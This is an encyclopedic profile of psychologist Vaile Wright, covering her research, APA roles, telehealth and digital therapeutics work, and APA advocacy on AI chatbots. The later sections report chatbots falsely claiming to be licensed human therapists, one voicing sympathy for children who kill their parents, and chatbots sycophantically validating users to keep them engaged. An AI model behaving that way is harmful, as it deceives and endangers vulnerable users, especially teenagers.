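# C. Vaile Wright: psychologist and director of health care innovation at the American Psychological Association

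## Who is Vaile Wright, and what training and research came first?

Caroline Vaile Wright is a psychologist and the senior director for health care innovation at the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. She is known publicly as Vaile Wright and has published as Caroline Vaile Wright, C. Vaile Wright and C. V. Wright. She now works on technology in mental health care and often speaks for the APA on artificial intelligence, especially chatbots that people use for emotional support. Her early research was on sexual harassment, violence between partners, and the psychological injuries that follow. Much of it examined when victims turn to the legal system and whether doing so helps them.

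Wright is the APA's first senior director of health care innovation, according to a biography from Division 42, the APA's division for psychologists in independent practice, and *Vaile Wright*, a profile by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Both list a PhD from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and a licence to practise in the District of Columbia.

### The APA and the psychologist's licence

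Wright testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in September 2025. In the written testimony, the American Psychological Association described itself as the country's largest scientific and professional organisation for psychology, with over 173,000 members and affiliates. These are clinicians, researchers, teachers, consultants and students. Fielding News, the news service of a graduate university in California, had earlier reported that the association had 157,000 members, 54 divisions, each for a subfield of psychology, and ties to 60 state, territorial and Canadian provincial associations.

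The APA is partly a learned society. It publishes journals and books, accredits training programmes, and issues guidelines on how to treat particular disorders. It also advocates for the profession. In the 2025 testimony, which is typical of that work, it asked Congress for new laws and federal research money. The two roles are usually compatible, but both matter when weighing what an APA official says about products that might compete with psychologists.

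(The American Psychiatric Association, which has the same initials, is a separate body for psychiatrists, who are physicians. It publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the standard American reference for diagnosis. "APA" here always means the psychologists.)

Wright has a research doctorate in psychology and is also a licensed psychologist, authorised to practise by a state or the District of Columbia. Many research psychologists never apply for a licence. Besides a doctorate, licensing boards generally require a period of supervised practice and a pass in an examination, and they can discipline psychologists or revoke their licences.

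### Illinois and Louise Fitzgerald

Wright received her doctorate in 2007. Louise Fitzgerald, a psychologist who had been publishing on measuring sexual harassment since the 1980s, chaired her committee.

Division 42 gives the subject of Wright's degree as counseling psychology, the branch of the field that trains practitioners to help people with emotional, social and work problems. The university's record of her thesis lists "Educational Psychology" as both department and discipline. The two descriptions are compatible because counseling psychology at Illinois was a division of the educational psychology department, so a student could train in counseling psychology and graduate from the larger department. Alayne Ormerod, a colleague of Fitzgerald's who taught there from 1998 to 2002, lists her post in her *Curriculum Vitae* as assistant professor in the "Division of Counseling Psychology,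 Department of Educational Psychology".

Fitzgerald also chaired the committee for Angela Lawson's thesis, *Having Your Day in Court* (2007), on the psychological impact of harassment litigation. The university filed Lawson's thesis under Psychology, while Wright finished a closely related one the same year in a different department.

### Who joins a lawsuit, and who stays in it

In *Finding One's Voice*, Wright (2007) studied women who worked for a national financial firm that faced a class action over sexual harassment. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group, and members of the group have to decide whether to take part. Wright could therefore study a large number of women from one employer who had faced the same legal choice and chosen differently, an opportunity harassment researchers seldom get.

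The first of the thesis's two studies compared 1,218 women who joined the suit with 465 who decided against it. Wright used logistic regression, a method that estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome shift with each of several factors while the others stay fixed. Three factors separated the groups:

- organisational climate, which in this field means how far employees think their employer tolerates harassment;
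- symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness after a trauma;
- "primary appraisal", a person's first judgement of what an event means for them, and here specifically a sense of demoralisation.

In the second study, Wright followed up with 492 of the litigants after two years to examine what predicted whether they persisted with the case. The predictors this time were PTSD symptoms, financial dependence and level of education.

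PTSD symptoms are the only factor on both lists. Joining the lawsuit was related to how the workplace felt and how demoralised a woman was, while staying in it was related to money and education. That difference makes sense, because living through a years-long lawsuit is expensive even for someone who pays no legal fees.

"Predicted" here means a statistical association, and the first study is weak evidence of causation. The women answered the survey after choosing whether to litigate, so the strain of being a litigant could have produced some of the symptoms associated with litigating. Fitzgerald's group later followed the same litigants for longer and traced their PTSD symptoms to the original harassment rather than to the lawsuit, which eases that concern. The second study retained only 492 of 1,218 women, about 40 per cent. If the women who dropped out of the research resembled those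 who dropped out of the case, the comparison may have missed some of the differences between the women who stayed in the case and those who left. All of the data also come from a single firm in a single industry.

Wright and Fitzgerald turned the material into two journal articles. The first, published in *Psychology of Women Quarterly* in 2007, dealt with how women appraised their harassment during the litigation. The second, published in *Law and Human Behavior* in 2009, covered the decision to join the litigation. Its title uses "correlates", a more careful word than the "predicting" used in the thesis.

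### The military surveys

While Wright was a student, Fitzgerald's group also worked for the US armed forces, which regularly survey their members about harassment and discrimination. Ormerod's publication list includes four technical reports on those surveys, dated 2003, 2005, 2007 and 2008, co-written by a "C. V. Wright". Two cover surveys of active-duty members on gender relations (an earlier one was more broadly titled a "status of the armed forces" survey), one covers a survey of the reserves, and one covers a survey on equal opportunity. The reports deal with "scales and measures", meaning which questions belong together, how to combine the answers into a score, and whether the score is reliable enough to use.

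In 2006 the group also reviewed research on sexual harassment and assault for the Army Research Institute and made recommendations. At a conference in Florida in November 2003, Ormerod and C. V. Wright presented a model of workplace retaliation against service members after an episode of what the military called "unprofessional gender-related behavior".

The C. V. Wright on these reports is almost certainly Caroline Vaile Wright. The co-authors include Fitzgerald, Lawson and Linda Collinsworth, who all either published with her under her full name or worked with her on the litigation research. The dates also match the years of her doctorate, and the reports come from the same small laboratory and cover the same subject.

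Wright continued the research from Fitzgerald's laboratory after the thesis. *Why Did This Happen to Me?* (Wright, Collinsworth and Fitzgerald, 2010) examined whether disrupted "cognitive schemas" help explain how a traumatic experience leads to psychological harm in victims of sexual trauma. These schemas are a person's settled beliefs about such things as safety, trust and their own worth.

A woman who sues over sexual harassment often has to undergo a forensic examination, in which a clinician judges whether she has a disorder and whether the harassment or something else caused it. In *The evaluation of sexual harassment litigants* (2013), Lawson, Wright and Fitzgerald tested three instruments against a formal diagnosis of PTSD in a sample of plaintiffs. The instruments were scales from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2 (a long true-or-false questionnaire that forensic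 psychologists often use), the Trauma Symptom Inventory and a PTSD scale for victims of crime. Each predicted the diagnosis well alone, and together they were more accurate. They concluded that using several validated measures with a structured diagnostic interview could reduce bias in these evaluations.

### Protection orders and women in shelters

Wright's other line of research, with the psychologist Dawn Johnson, was on partner violence. Wright and Johnson (2009), in *Correlates for legal help-seeking*, studied 227 women in shelters for victims of such violence, looking at criminal prosecution and civil protection orders, which are court orders telling an abuser to keep away. PTSD symptoms, support from other people and earlier experience with police officers were all associated with legal help-seeking. Wright, Perez and Johnson (2010), in *The Mediating Role of Empowerment for African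 American Women*, examined the role of empowerment in the link between partner violence and its psychological consequences.

Therapeutic jurisprudence is a school of legal thought which holds that legal procedures themselves help or harm people's mental health, regardless of who wins. Wright and Johnson (2012) tested this idea in *Encouraging Legal Help Seeking for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* with 106 women from shelters, 55 per cent of them African American. They assessed each woman at the start and again six months after she left the shelter, then compared the changes in women who had a protection order against their most recent abuser with the changes in women who had none.

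Women with an order improved more than those without one. The effect size was .16 for PTSD symptoms, which is large by the usual rules of thumb in psychology, and .09 for further sexual victimisation, which is medium. An effect size of .16 here means that whether a woman had an order was associated with 16 per cent of the variation in how much symptoms changed.

Wright and Johnson took the results as support for the theory and suggested that an order can improve mental health. It may well do so, but nobody assigned the orders at random. The 2009 study had found that women who seek legal help differ from women who don't in their symptoms, social support and dealings with police, and any of these differences could affect recovery. If the women with orders also started out with worse symptoms, some of their larger improvement would be due to the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards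 the average. Both papers advise services to offer legal and psychological help together, which remains fairly sound advice because it doesn't depend on the order itself improving mental health.

### From a public hospital to the APA

Little is documented about Wright's years between the doctorate and the APA. The 2013 paper with Lawson and Fitzgerald places Wright in the psychology department of Saint Elizabeths Hospital, the public psychiatric hospital in Washington. This is the only employer from the period that a reliable source names. A biography carried by the bookseller MNG Bookshop lists clinical, research, management, training and teaching work in hospitals (inpatient and outpatient), government, non-profit organisations and universities, but gives no names or dates.

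No reliable source gives the year Wright joined the APA. The hospital affiliation in 2013 and an APA book from 2020 suggest a date between those years, but journal affiliations can lag behind a job change, so Wright may have joined before 2013.

The bookseller's biography lists Wright as "Director of Research and Special Projects", responsible for programmes and policies to expand opportunities for professional psychology. KCRW's *Dr. Vaile Wright*, an undated contributor page from a public radio station in California, lists the title as "Director of research and policy". These could be successive posts or one post under a changed name, and it isn't possible to tell which title came first.

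Wright edited the 2020 *Casebook to the APA clinical practice guideline for the treatment of PTSD* with two APA colleagues, Lynn Bufka, who was the associate executive director for practice research and policy, and Raquel Halfond, who ran the APA's clinical practice guidelines. The library catalogue lists the second editor as "Wright, Caroline Vaile", the name on the Illinois thesis, which indicates that the harassment researcher and the APA official are the same person.

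A clinical practice guideline recommends treatments for a disorder based on research, but it can't easily show therapists how to carry them out with a patient. The casebook was meant to fill that gap. Its chapters explain each treatment in the PTSD guideline for adults, summarise the evidence for it and work through detailed cases. The treatments include prolonged exposure, in which patients go back over the memory of the trauma and approach what they have been avoiding, and cognitive processing therapy, in which they examine the beliefs it left them with. Wright, Collinsworth and Fitzgerald had studied much the same beliefs ten years earlier. The book also covers eye movement desensitization and reprocessing, narrative exposure therapy and four medications, and it sets out the core competencies clinicians need before treating PTSD.

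The American Psychological Association's written testimony to Congress in September 2025 lists Wright, who had previously held research posts, as the association's senior director of health care innovation.

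## What has Wright done on telehealth and digital mental health?

### The Office of Health Care Innovation

It isn't clear when the APA set up the Office of Health Care Innovation or when Wright became its first senior director, as her biographies give no dates. She had the title by November 2023, when she spoke in *Psychologists and Behavioral Health Tech*, an online seminar from the training company PESI. The office appears by name in June 2024 on the APA's page for *Tech Talk with the Experts*, an advice column for psychologists.

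In *Mental Health Crisis*, a podcast interview with Anthony Stanowski, Wright said that much of her job is working out how to use new technology safely and effectively to make care more accessible and efficient. Her office also works on measuring whether care helps. *Leanna Fortunato*, the American Telemedicine Association's profile of the office's director of quality and innovation, mentions "measurement-based care", in which clinicians regularly track patients' symptoms and adjust treatment accordingly.

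In November 2024 the APA merged its practice, education and science directorates into one department. Wright reported to Lynn Bufka, the head of Practice and Wright's co-editor on the PTSD casebook, according to the APA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2024) on the change. The APA moved its health care financing staff to the Advocacy Office at the same time, so the main work on what insurers pay psychologists happens outside Wright's office.

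### Telehealth during the pandemic and after

Only about a fifth of psychologists used telehealth before 2020. Wright told Stanowski that she hadn't learned it as a student. One legal obstacle was that psychologists generally need a licence in the state where the patient is. According to Medical Xpress (2020), the APA asked states on 25 March 2020 to suspend that requirement temporarily for remote care, and also urged insurers to act quickly.

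Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, made that appeal, while Wright explained the change to the public. She "absolutely" recommended telehealth in an interview with Dickey in *Managing Your Coronavirus Anxiety*, published early in the pandemic, and said the APA was preparing resources for psychologists who had never offered it. She warned that the rules differed by state and that some insurers might not pay.

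Wright also contributed to telehealth research as the fourth of six authors on a 2022 article, led by Lin, about how difficulties with telehealth related to psychologists' response to the pandemic. From 2020, the APA surveyed a random sample of licensed psychologists every autumn. It cites the article for the survey's methods in *Post-Pandemic Telehealth Practices Among Psychologists*, a post for the American Telemedicine Association, the telehealth industry's trade body.

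The surveys show that psychologists moved quickly to telehealth and then partly returned to seeing patients in person. The share of fully remote practices fell from 80% in 2020 to 21% in 2023, according to the American Telemedicine Association post. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Virtual, in-office or hybrid treatment*, which reported on the 2022 survey, put the share at 47% in 2021 and 31% in 2022. Few psychologists gave up telehealth altogether. The share who saw every patient in person was 4% in 2021, 11% in 2022 and about 12% in 2023, and most of the rest mixed the two. The increase from 2022 to 2023 is too small to mean anything, since the American Psychological Association's *Audio-only telehealth services remain a key part of professional service* (2024) gives sample sizes of 2,295 for 2022 and only 561 for 2023.

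In the latest of these surveys, 96% of psychologists agreed that telehealth had proved its worth as a therapeutic tool, and the same share planned to keep offering it, though 27% thought it lacked a personal connection. Psychologists sell this service, however, and their opinion of it doesn't show whether patients got better.

One statistic that Wright uses needs correcting because it combines two different measures. In slides for advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Wright (2025), in *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices & MH Technologies*, put the 21% of psychologists who used telehealth before 2020 next to a "12-fold" rise to about 86%. The APA's post has the same pairing. The 12-fold rise was actually in the share of psychologists' *clinical work* done remotely, which went from 7.07% to 85.53%, according to *COVID-19 has sparked a 12-fold increase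 in the remote delivery* in VCU News, a report from the university that led the research. The share of *psychologists* using telehealth can't have risen even fivefold from 21%, because that would exceed 100%.

Licensing remained a problem after the emergency. A third of the 1,787 psychologists in the 2020 survey had treated patients in another state, according to Health Populi (2020). By 2023 psychologists named cross-state rules among the top obstacles to continuing with telehealth, along with payment and patients' access to technology. In its post, the APA asks insurers and policymakers for flexibility, but the post has no named author, and Wright's own recorded comment on state lines adds little to her 2020 warning. She has been more explicit about payment, telling the FDA's advisers that low rates and heavy paperwork put clinicians off taking insurance and that insurers' payment models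 don't suit new technology.

The APA also revised its telepsychology guidelines in August 2024. A task force led by Sara Smucker Barnwell, a telehealth consultant, produced the new *APA Guidelines for the Practice of Telepsychology*, and the APA's governing council approved them.

Wright writes in her slides that telehealth and online therapy platforms "Can Increase Access But Not Reach". She presumably means that a video session saves the patient a trip but still takes an hour of a psychologist's time. If so, telehealth can't make up for a shortage of psychologists, which helps explain why so much of her later work is about software.

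### The Mental Health Technology Advisory Committee

According to PESI, Wright started the APA's Mental Health Technology Advisory Committee and is its staff lead. She and three other founding members presented the committee in a PESI seminar in November 2023. They wanted to bring academic psychology and the technology industry closer, and to help psychologists moving from clinics or research into technology companies.

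The other three already worked in that industry. Jessica Jackson, the chair, had a private practice in Houston and a job at Modern Health, a digital mental health start-up. David Cooper directed mental health product strategy at the telehealth company Teladoc. Kay Nikiforova worked at Violet, which trains clinicians in cultural competence. PESI's listing disclosed these jobs. All three also held office in the group Therapists in Tech. People with these jobs know how companies build and sell software, which is useful to the APA, but it also means that the APA takes advice on digital mental health from people whose employers sell it.

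The committee's work includes the seminar, and some of its members also write for *Tech Talk with the Experts*, where a panel of six answers psychologists' questions each month about choosing software and using AI responsibly. At least three of the panelists have sat on the committee: Cooper, Nikiforova and Marie Onakomaiya, a neuroscientist and epidemiologist.

The APA has also published longer guides, including ones on evaluating AI tools (October 2024) and note-taking software (2025). Alliant International University's *Helpful Links Regarding the Use of AI* credits both to the APA alone, so it's hard to tell how much Wright or the committee contributed.

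### What the products claim, and what the FDA reviews

In autumn 2024 Wright was one of five contributors to *Unlocking the Power of Digital Health*, a paper that the APA produced with One Mind, the Society for Digital Mental Health and the drug company Otsuka. It sorted the field into mobile health, telehealth, health information technology, digital therapeutics and wellness apps, with no separate category for chatbots. A year later, in the slides for the FDA's advisers, Wright divided chatbots into three categories.

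Wright puts ChatGPT and Character.AI in one group, but separating them makes the arguments about AI in mental health easier to follow, because a character chatbot may introduce itself as a psychologist.

| Class | Example | What the maker claims | FDA review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | ChatGPT | Nothing about mental health | No |
| Character chatbot | A persona on Character.AI | Entertainment or company | No |
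| Wellness app | Woebot or Sonia, both chatbots | Help with stress or wellbeing | No |
| Digital therapeutic | Software for insomnia | Treatment of a named disorder | Yes |
| Administrative tool | An AI scribe, which drafts a clinician's notes | Less paperwork | Not if it makes no medical claim |

The entries in the FDA column depend on those in the claims column. Suppose a company writes software that delivers a six-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, which teaches people to get up at a fixed time and spend less of the night lying awake in bed. If the company advertises the course as a treatment for insomnia, the software is a medical device. The company then has to show the FDA that the software is safe and effective, and patients need a prescription or an order from a licensed clinician.

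If the company sells the same course to the same people who can't sleep, but as a way to "build restful habits", it becomes a wellness app. Wright told Scientific American, in *Why ChatGPT Shouldn't Be Your Therapist*, that many such apps state in the fine print that they don't treat mental health conditions, so their makers don't have to show even a minimal level of safety or effectiveness. The wellness version is also cheaper to bring to market, so a company that pays for trials may have to compete with one that skipped them.

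A chatbot could in principle go through FDA review like any other software. In November 2025, Wright told the FDA's advisers that she wasn't aware of any AI chatbot that had passed, though she expected some would soon.

In a grey area called enforcement discretion, the FDA chooses not to apply its device rules to some software, generally because it considers the risk low. Wright asked for a public list of the products that have clearance and those in this grey area. She also wanted it made clear whether the FDA or the company selling a product decides that it belongs there. Consumers can't easily find out a product's status, or who decided it, from an app store.

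### The case for digital therapeutics

Wright's case for digital tools starts with the shortage of clinicians. "We can't just manufacture more people", she told Stanowski. Existing clinicians are often in the wrong places, don't speak a patient's language or don't take insurance. Most patients who see one are offered a weekly 45-minute session, medication or both. Software could treat some of the people who can't see one.

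Wright prefers digital therapeutics to other software because they deliver evidence-based treatments, go through FDA review and keep a licensed clinician in charge. In the written testimony to the House in 2025, the American Psychological Association (APA) called them "a responsible pathway for innovation" that AI tools might follow. Wright had been making the case for them since at least January 2024, when she spoke at the CES technology fair with the chief medical officer of Big Health, a digital therapeutics company, in the session *Making Digital Health Interventions Accessible and Affordable* (2024). She has also explained the products on the APA's podcast, Speaking of Psychology, in the episode *Digital therapeutics and mental health apps, with Vaile Wright, PhD*.

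The 2024 paper is more favorable to digital therapeutics. It describes their clinical effectiveness as established, especially for depression and anxiety, and suggests that they have "perhaps the greatest potential" of the digital options. This assessment may reflect who was involved. Otsuka is a drug company, and Adam Gazzaley, another of the five contributors, co-founded Akili, which makes digital therapeutics. Wright reported no conflicts of interest to the FDA's advisers. The paper acknowledges that most products are for English speakers and that poor or rural patients may lack the internet connection to use them. It also describes some digital therapeutics as available without a prescription, whereas Wright's slides include a clinician's order in the definition.

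That order matters to the APA's members. Most psychologists can't prescribe drugs, but Wright's slides list them among the clinicians who can order a digital therapeutic. Digital therapeutics therefore give psychologists something new to offer, whereas wellness apps and chatbots might replace them. Wright's preference suits the profession her employer represents, but her argument may still be right, since FDA review is a real advantage for patients.

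Price has limited the use of these products. The software costs roughly $300 to $1,500 a year and health insurance doesn't usually cover it, according to an article by the American Psychological Association. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began paying for products with FDA authorisation on 1 January 2025, if the treatment is medically necessary and fits an existing benefit category. New England Psychologist's *Medicare covers FDA approved mental health digital therapeutics* quotes a clinical psychologist, Alice Connors-Kellgren, who regards them as a supplement to other treatment and thinks clinicians should keep seeing the patients who use them. Used that way, the products would save too little of clinicians' time to support the argument that they can make up for the shortage of clinicians.

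### AI scribes, and the apps people abandon

Wright claims less for AI scribes, which summarise a therapy session and draft the progress note. She told Stanowski that they don't put "more hours in the day" and won't solve the mental health crisis, but that they might reduce burnout and so keep clinicians in the profession longer. In the APA's 2020 survey, 41% of psychologists reported burnout, though that was in the first year of the pandemic.

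Wright offered only anecdotal evidence that scribes help. One psychologist who could no longer type well found a scribe useful, and some patients, mostly in physical health care, felt their clinician listened more when not typing. Mental health clinicians have been slower to adopt scribes, partly because many don't keep electronic records. In her FDA slides, she listed privacy worries and "unclear benefits" among the barriers. Privacy is a bigger problem in mental health care than in most of medicine because the software has to process what patients say in therapy.

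Wright concedes that digital therapeutics face a more basic difficulty in keeping users. She told Scientific American that most people who download a mental health app use it once and abandon it, and that even well-developed wellness apps often struggle to hold people's attention, though she gave no figures. Patients may use a digital therapeutic more if a clinician orders it and asks about it at the next appointment, but they can still quit, and a treatment that worked in a trial won't help someone who stops after the first lesson. In the same interview, Wright said people keep going back to ChatGPT, which wasn't designed for mental health care, because it is so engaging to talk to.

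## How did Wright become a leading APA voice on AI chatbots?

Wright was already an APA spokesperson and ran its office for health care technology when two lawsuits against Character.AI made chatbots a pressing matter for the association in late 2024. Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, took the complaint to the federal government, and Wright answered reporters' questions about it. Within about a year, she was also speaking about chatbots to Congress, the FDA's advisers and the technology industry.

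### Speaking for the APA before chatbots

Wright began doing media work before she took her present job. A contributor page at the radio station KCRW lists her under an earlier research title, and she gave Dickey the interview on coronavirus anxiety early in the pandemic. That spring, Evans lobbied the states on telehealth while Wright explained it to the public, and they later divided the work on chatbots in much the same way.

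The American Psychological Association describes Wright as a "prominent spokesperson for APA" in her biography on *Unlocking the Power of AI to Transform Mental Health Care*, a page for a January 2026 conference session. According to the biography, she speaks about stress, telehealth and technology, AI, and access to care to outlets including CNN, The Washington Post and NPR. APA Division 42 uses almost the same sentence but omits stress, leaving only subjects that are part of her current job.

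Wright seems to have taken on AI as part of that job. In August 2025, the presenter of WBUR's radio programme *Our mental health in the hands of AI* said Wright had been following AI in therapy "for the last year or two". That would mean she started in 2023 or 2024, probably before the lawsuits.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI lets people create characters and chat with those made by other users. Anyone can create a "psychologist" there, with no expert involved. One such character had taken part in more than 4.9 million chats, according to the American Psychological Association's written testimony to the House in September 2025.

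In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide filed the first lawsuit, suing Character.AI and its funder Google. The boy had formed a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the chatbots, according to Harrison Dupré's Futurism article *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*. Evans instead drew attention to the boy's conversations with a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist.

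The second lawsuit came from Texas in December 2024 and concerned J.F., a 17-year-old with autism who used chatbots more and more obsessively and fought with his parents. He lashed out when they tried to limit his screen time, according to the lawsuit, as described in a New York Times report reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). During that period he confided in a fictional psychologist on Character.AI. His parents' lawyers also argued that the site's many therapist characters broke laws against practising without a licence.

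The lawsuits made much wider allegations, including sexual abuse and manipulation of minors, but the APA concentrated on the chatbots posing as therapists. This issue was closest to its own business, because state licensing separates its members from anyone else who offers to listen. It also required the least proof of causation. Showing that a chatbot had no licence is much easier than showing that a therapist character in particular made either boy worse, since both boys used the app heavily and the claims were the families' allegations.

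The APA wasn't always careful with the details. The most disturbing evidence in its House testimony is a message, taken from a lawsuit, in which a chatbot expressed some understanding of children who kill their parents after years of abuse. The testimony's summary attributes the message to the "psychologist" with millions of chats. The body attributes it only to "a Character.ai chatbot", as does *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025), the APA's testimony to the Senate two weeks later. The more cautious attribution is the safer one to use. If another character produced the message, it is still alarming, but it isn't an example of a fake psychologist encouraging violence.

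### The letter to the FTC

Evans wrote to the FTC in December 2024, asking it to investigate. A footnote to Wright's House testimony dates the APA's web page on the request to 15 July 2024, but this looks like a mistake. Evans can't have sent the letter by then, because it relied on both lawsuits, which the families didn't file until October and December. Harris (2025), who quotes the letter at some length, also dates it to December 2024. Prinstein's Senate testimony dates the same web page to 12 January 2025, which is probably when the APA posted it. The footnotes to Wright's testimony also appear to misdate the APA's health advisory on AI and adolescents to May 2024, while Prinstein dates it to 2025.

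In the letter, Evans complained that chatbots on apps such as Character.AI were posing as humans and licensed professionals, which he thought fell "squarely within the mission of the FTC" to stop deceptive practices. He also complained that nobody was checking the products, which had no FDA clearance and didn't have to comply with HIPAA (the federal health privacy law) or show that they were safe and effective. Evans added that the technology might have widened access to care if used alongside psychologists, but was instead putting vulnerable people in danger.

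It made sense for the APA to go to the FTC about character chatbots, which are sold as entertainment and so fall outside FDA review. A deception case depends on whether a claim is likely to mislead consumers, so the FTC could act without finding that a chatbot was a medical device or had damaged anyone's mental health. The APA also asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which deals with dangerous goods, to look into the chatbots.

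A Character.AI spokesperson responded by pointing to a notice under every chat saying that the character is not a real person and that users should treat its messages as fiction. The company had added a further warning to characters with words like "psychologist" or "doctor" in their names. Users also write the characters, so the company could argue that it never claimed a licence for anyone. When Harrison Dupré tried one of the popular therapist characters, its replies stated that it was human, was licensed and had a degree from Harvard. One reporter's chat can't show how often this happened, but it does show that the conversation could contradict the notice, and a distressed teenager is more likely to be reading the conversation.

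Wright's role at this point was to talk to the press. According to Harrison Dupré, she told Mashable, the news site that reported the letter, that the APA didn't oppose all chatbots. If people were serious about the mental health crisis, she said, the task was to get consumers "access to the right products that are actually going to help them". While Evans had written about danger and deception, Wright used the same news to argue for better software, already her office's main interest.

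Evans also appeared before an FTC panel and told it about the two teenagers, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025), another reprint of the New York Times report. The FTC wouldn't comment on the discussion, but it had just penalised DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and barred it from repeating the claim. That was a useful precedent for the APA, although DoNotPay had made the claim in its own advertising, while the claims on Character.AI were written by users.

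In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into AI companion products under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to hand over information. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide, rather than with either of the cases in the APA's letter. The inquiry came nine months after the letter, and at least one more death occurred in between, so the timing alone is poor evidence that the letter led to the inquiry.

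### From interviews to hearings

Through the first half of 2025, Wright was mostly a source for reporters. In June, Fortune (2025) quoted her on people who now take their symptoms to AI instead of Google. On 16 July she was the guest on *Can AI help solve the mental health crisis?* (2025), an episode of the APA's podcast Speaking of Psychology. In early August she described clinicians' views of AI therapy to the newsletter Healthcare Brew (2025). She said some understood why people turn to ChatGPT, some wanted AI kept out altogether, and the two groups overlapped.

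Two interviews that August reached a more general audience. Scientific American published a long question-and-answer piece with Wright and later ran it in the print magazine as "Your AI Therapist". On 20 August, the Boston public radio station WBUR played a recorded comment from Wright for Michael Alcee to respond to. Alcee and Maytal Eyal, both practising psychologists, were the programme's guests. Both outlets introduced Wright by her APA title.

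On 3 September 2025 Wright testified to the health subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on behalf of the APA and its member experts. The hearing was about opportunities for AI across American health care. Her written testimony also covered administrative software, biased algorithms and data privacy, but chatbots got the attention. In *Psychology experts call for AI age controls and chatbot tailoring* (2025), Route Fifty, a news site about state and local government, put age-specific limits and chatbots tailored to each user first among her recommendations.

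Two months later, on 6 November, she addressed the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The meeting was about medical devices for mental health that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The committee was a narrower and more technical audience than a House subcommittee, with more direct bearing on which products the FDA clears. Wright again spoke for the APA. Her recommendations begin "We urge policymakers", and her last slide gives her office's email address instead of her own.

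In January 2026 Wright appeared before two quite different audiences in eight days. She first spoke at CES, the technology trade show, for 40 minutes on 7 January, to an audience that the APA hoped would include company founders, investors and policymakers. The APA organised the session as part of its own series at the show, so her appearance shows that the APA chose her to address the industry, but not that the industry asked for her. The APA followed the session with a live webinar on 10 February in which Wright took questions.

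The other was a National Academy of Medicine webinar on 14 January. The academy's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* lists her as one of four panellists. The others came from Columbia University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and the Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people. This invitation did come from outside the APA, from a body with no stake in its views. The academy's disclaimer describes the opinions as the speakers' own, but its purpose is to keep the academy from appearing to endorse them, so it doesn't settle whether Wright was speaking for her employer.

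### Who speaks for the APA

Wright is one of at least three people who regularly speak for the APA on chatbots, so calling her its "main public voice" is too strong. Evans has a better claim to that description on formal matters. He signed the FTC letter, spoke to the FTC panel and provided the quotations when the APA released its survey of psychologists about chatbots, conducted in April 2026. *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, Scientific American's article on the survey, quotes Evans and Mitch Prinstein but not Wright, though the journalist who wrote it had interviewed her for the magazine the year before.

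Prinstein, who studies adolescent development, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025, thirteen days after Wright appeared in the House. He was then the APA's chief of psychology. The hearing was about harm from chatbots, and most of his testimony was about children and teenagers. By 2026 he was the APA's senior science adviser and a professor at the University of North Carolina. He also led the expert group behind the APA's guide to handling advice from AI, which came out at the same time as the survey.

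The three seem to divide the work roughly by subject. Evans deals with regulators and speaks for the association as a whole, Prinstein handles young people and the science of development, and Wright covers health care, the products and the companies that make them. Of the three, Wright is probably the usual voice on whether a chatbot can do a therapist's job. Their subjects overlap, though. Wright's House testimony has a section on adolescents, and Prinstein also brought up the "psychologist" on Character.AI. Evans discussed the APA's new "digital badge" scheme, which rates the evidence and privacy protections of mental health software, although that is very close to the work of Wright's office.

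The two testimonies also share a lot of wording. Both describe AI as "a tool built by humans", both use the example of an algorithm that underestimated how sick patients were when they had spent less on care, and both end by calling for psychological science in "the entire lifecycle of AI". The APA evidently prepared them from common material, so not every sentence of the House testimony can be taken as Wright's own thinking, and the two hearings are not evidence that two psychologists independently reached the same conclusions.

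In interviews, Wright mixes her own views with the APA's. With Scientific American, she used "I" when comparing a chatbot's replies with what she would do as a therapist and when looking forward to a properly tested mental health chatbot, but on legislation she gave "the APA's preference". Even her personal remarks can be well rehearsed. In both Scientific American and the WBUR recording, she said that people had turned to Google before chatbots and to self-help books before Google. Her forecast of a safe chatbot is also close to the APA's position, since Evans said in 2026 that psychologists weren't opposed to building on the technology. No public disagreement between Wright and the APA on chatbots has come to light, as one would expect of a spokesperson, so her private opinion is hard to separate from the association's.

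## What does Wright argue about AI chatbots, and does the evidence support it?

Wright objects to people using chatbots as if they were therapists. She gave her fullest explanation to Scientific American in August 2025. Good evidence supports parts of her argument, but her account of why chatbots flatter people goes beyond the evidence, and nobody has yet measured how much harm chatbots do.

### The case against using a chatbot as a therapist

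Some chatbots tell users that they are therapists or psychologists. Wright called this "pretty scary" because they can sound so convincing.

She also worries about chatbots that make no such claim. She said companies code them to keep people on the platform for as long as possible, and the chatbots do this by being "unconditionally validating and reinforcing, almost to the point of sycophancy". Suppose someone who barely eats writes that skipping dinner makes them feel in control. A therapist might sympathise with the feeling but would also question the skipped meals and help the person change the habit, whereas a chatbot that just agrees strengthens the habit.

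Privacy is another concern. A court can subpoena chat logs, and after a data breach someone's boss might read what they told a chatbot about their drinking. Courts can subpoena therapists as well, but therapists have to follow HIPAA, other confidentiality laws and their own ethics code.

Wright thinks children and teenagers are most at risk, partly because they may be less likely to trust their instincts when something feels wrong. She also said that people who are isolated or already have mental health problems are at risk.

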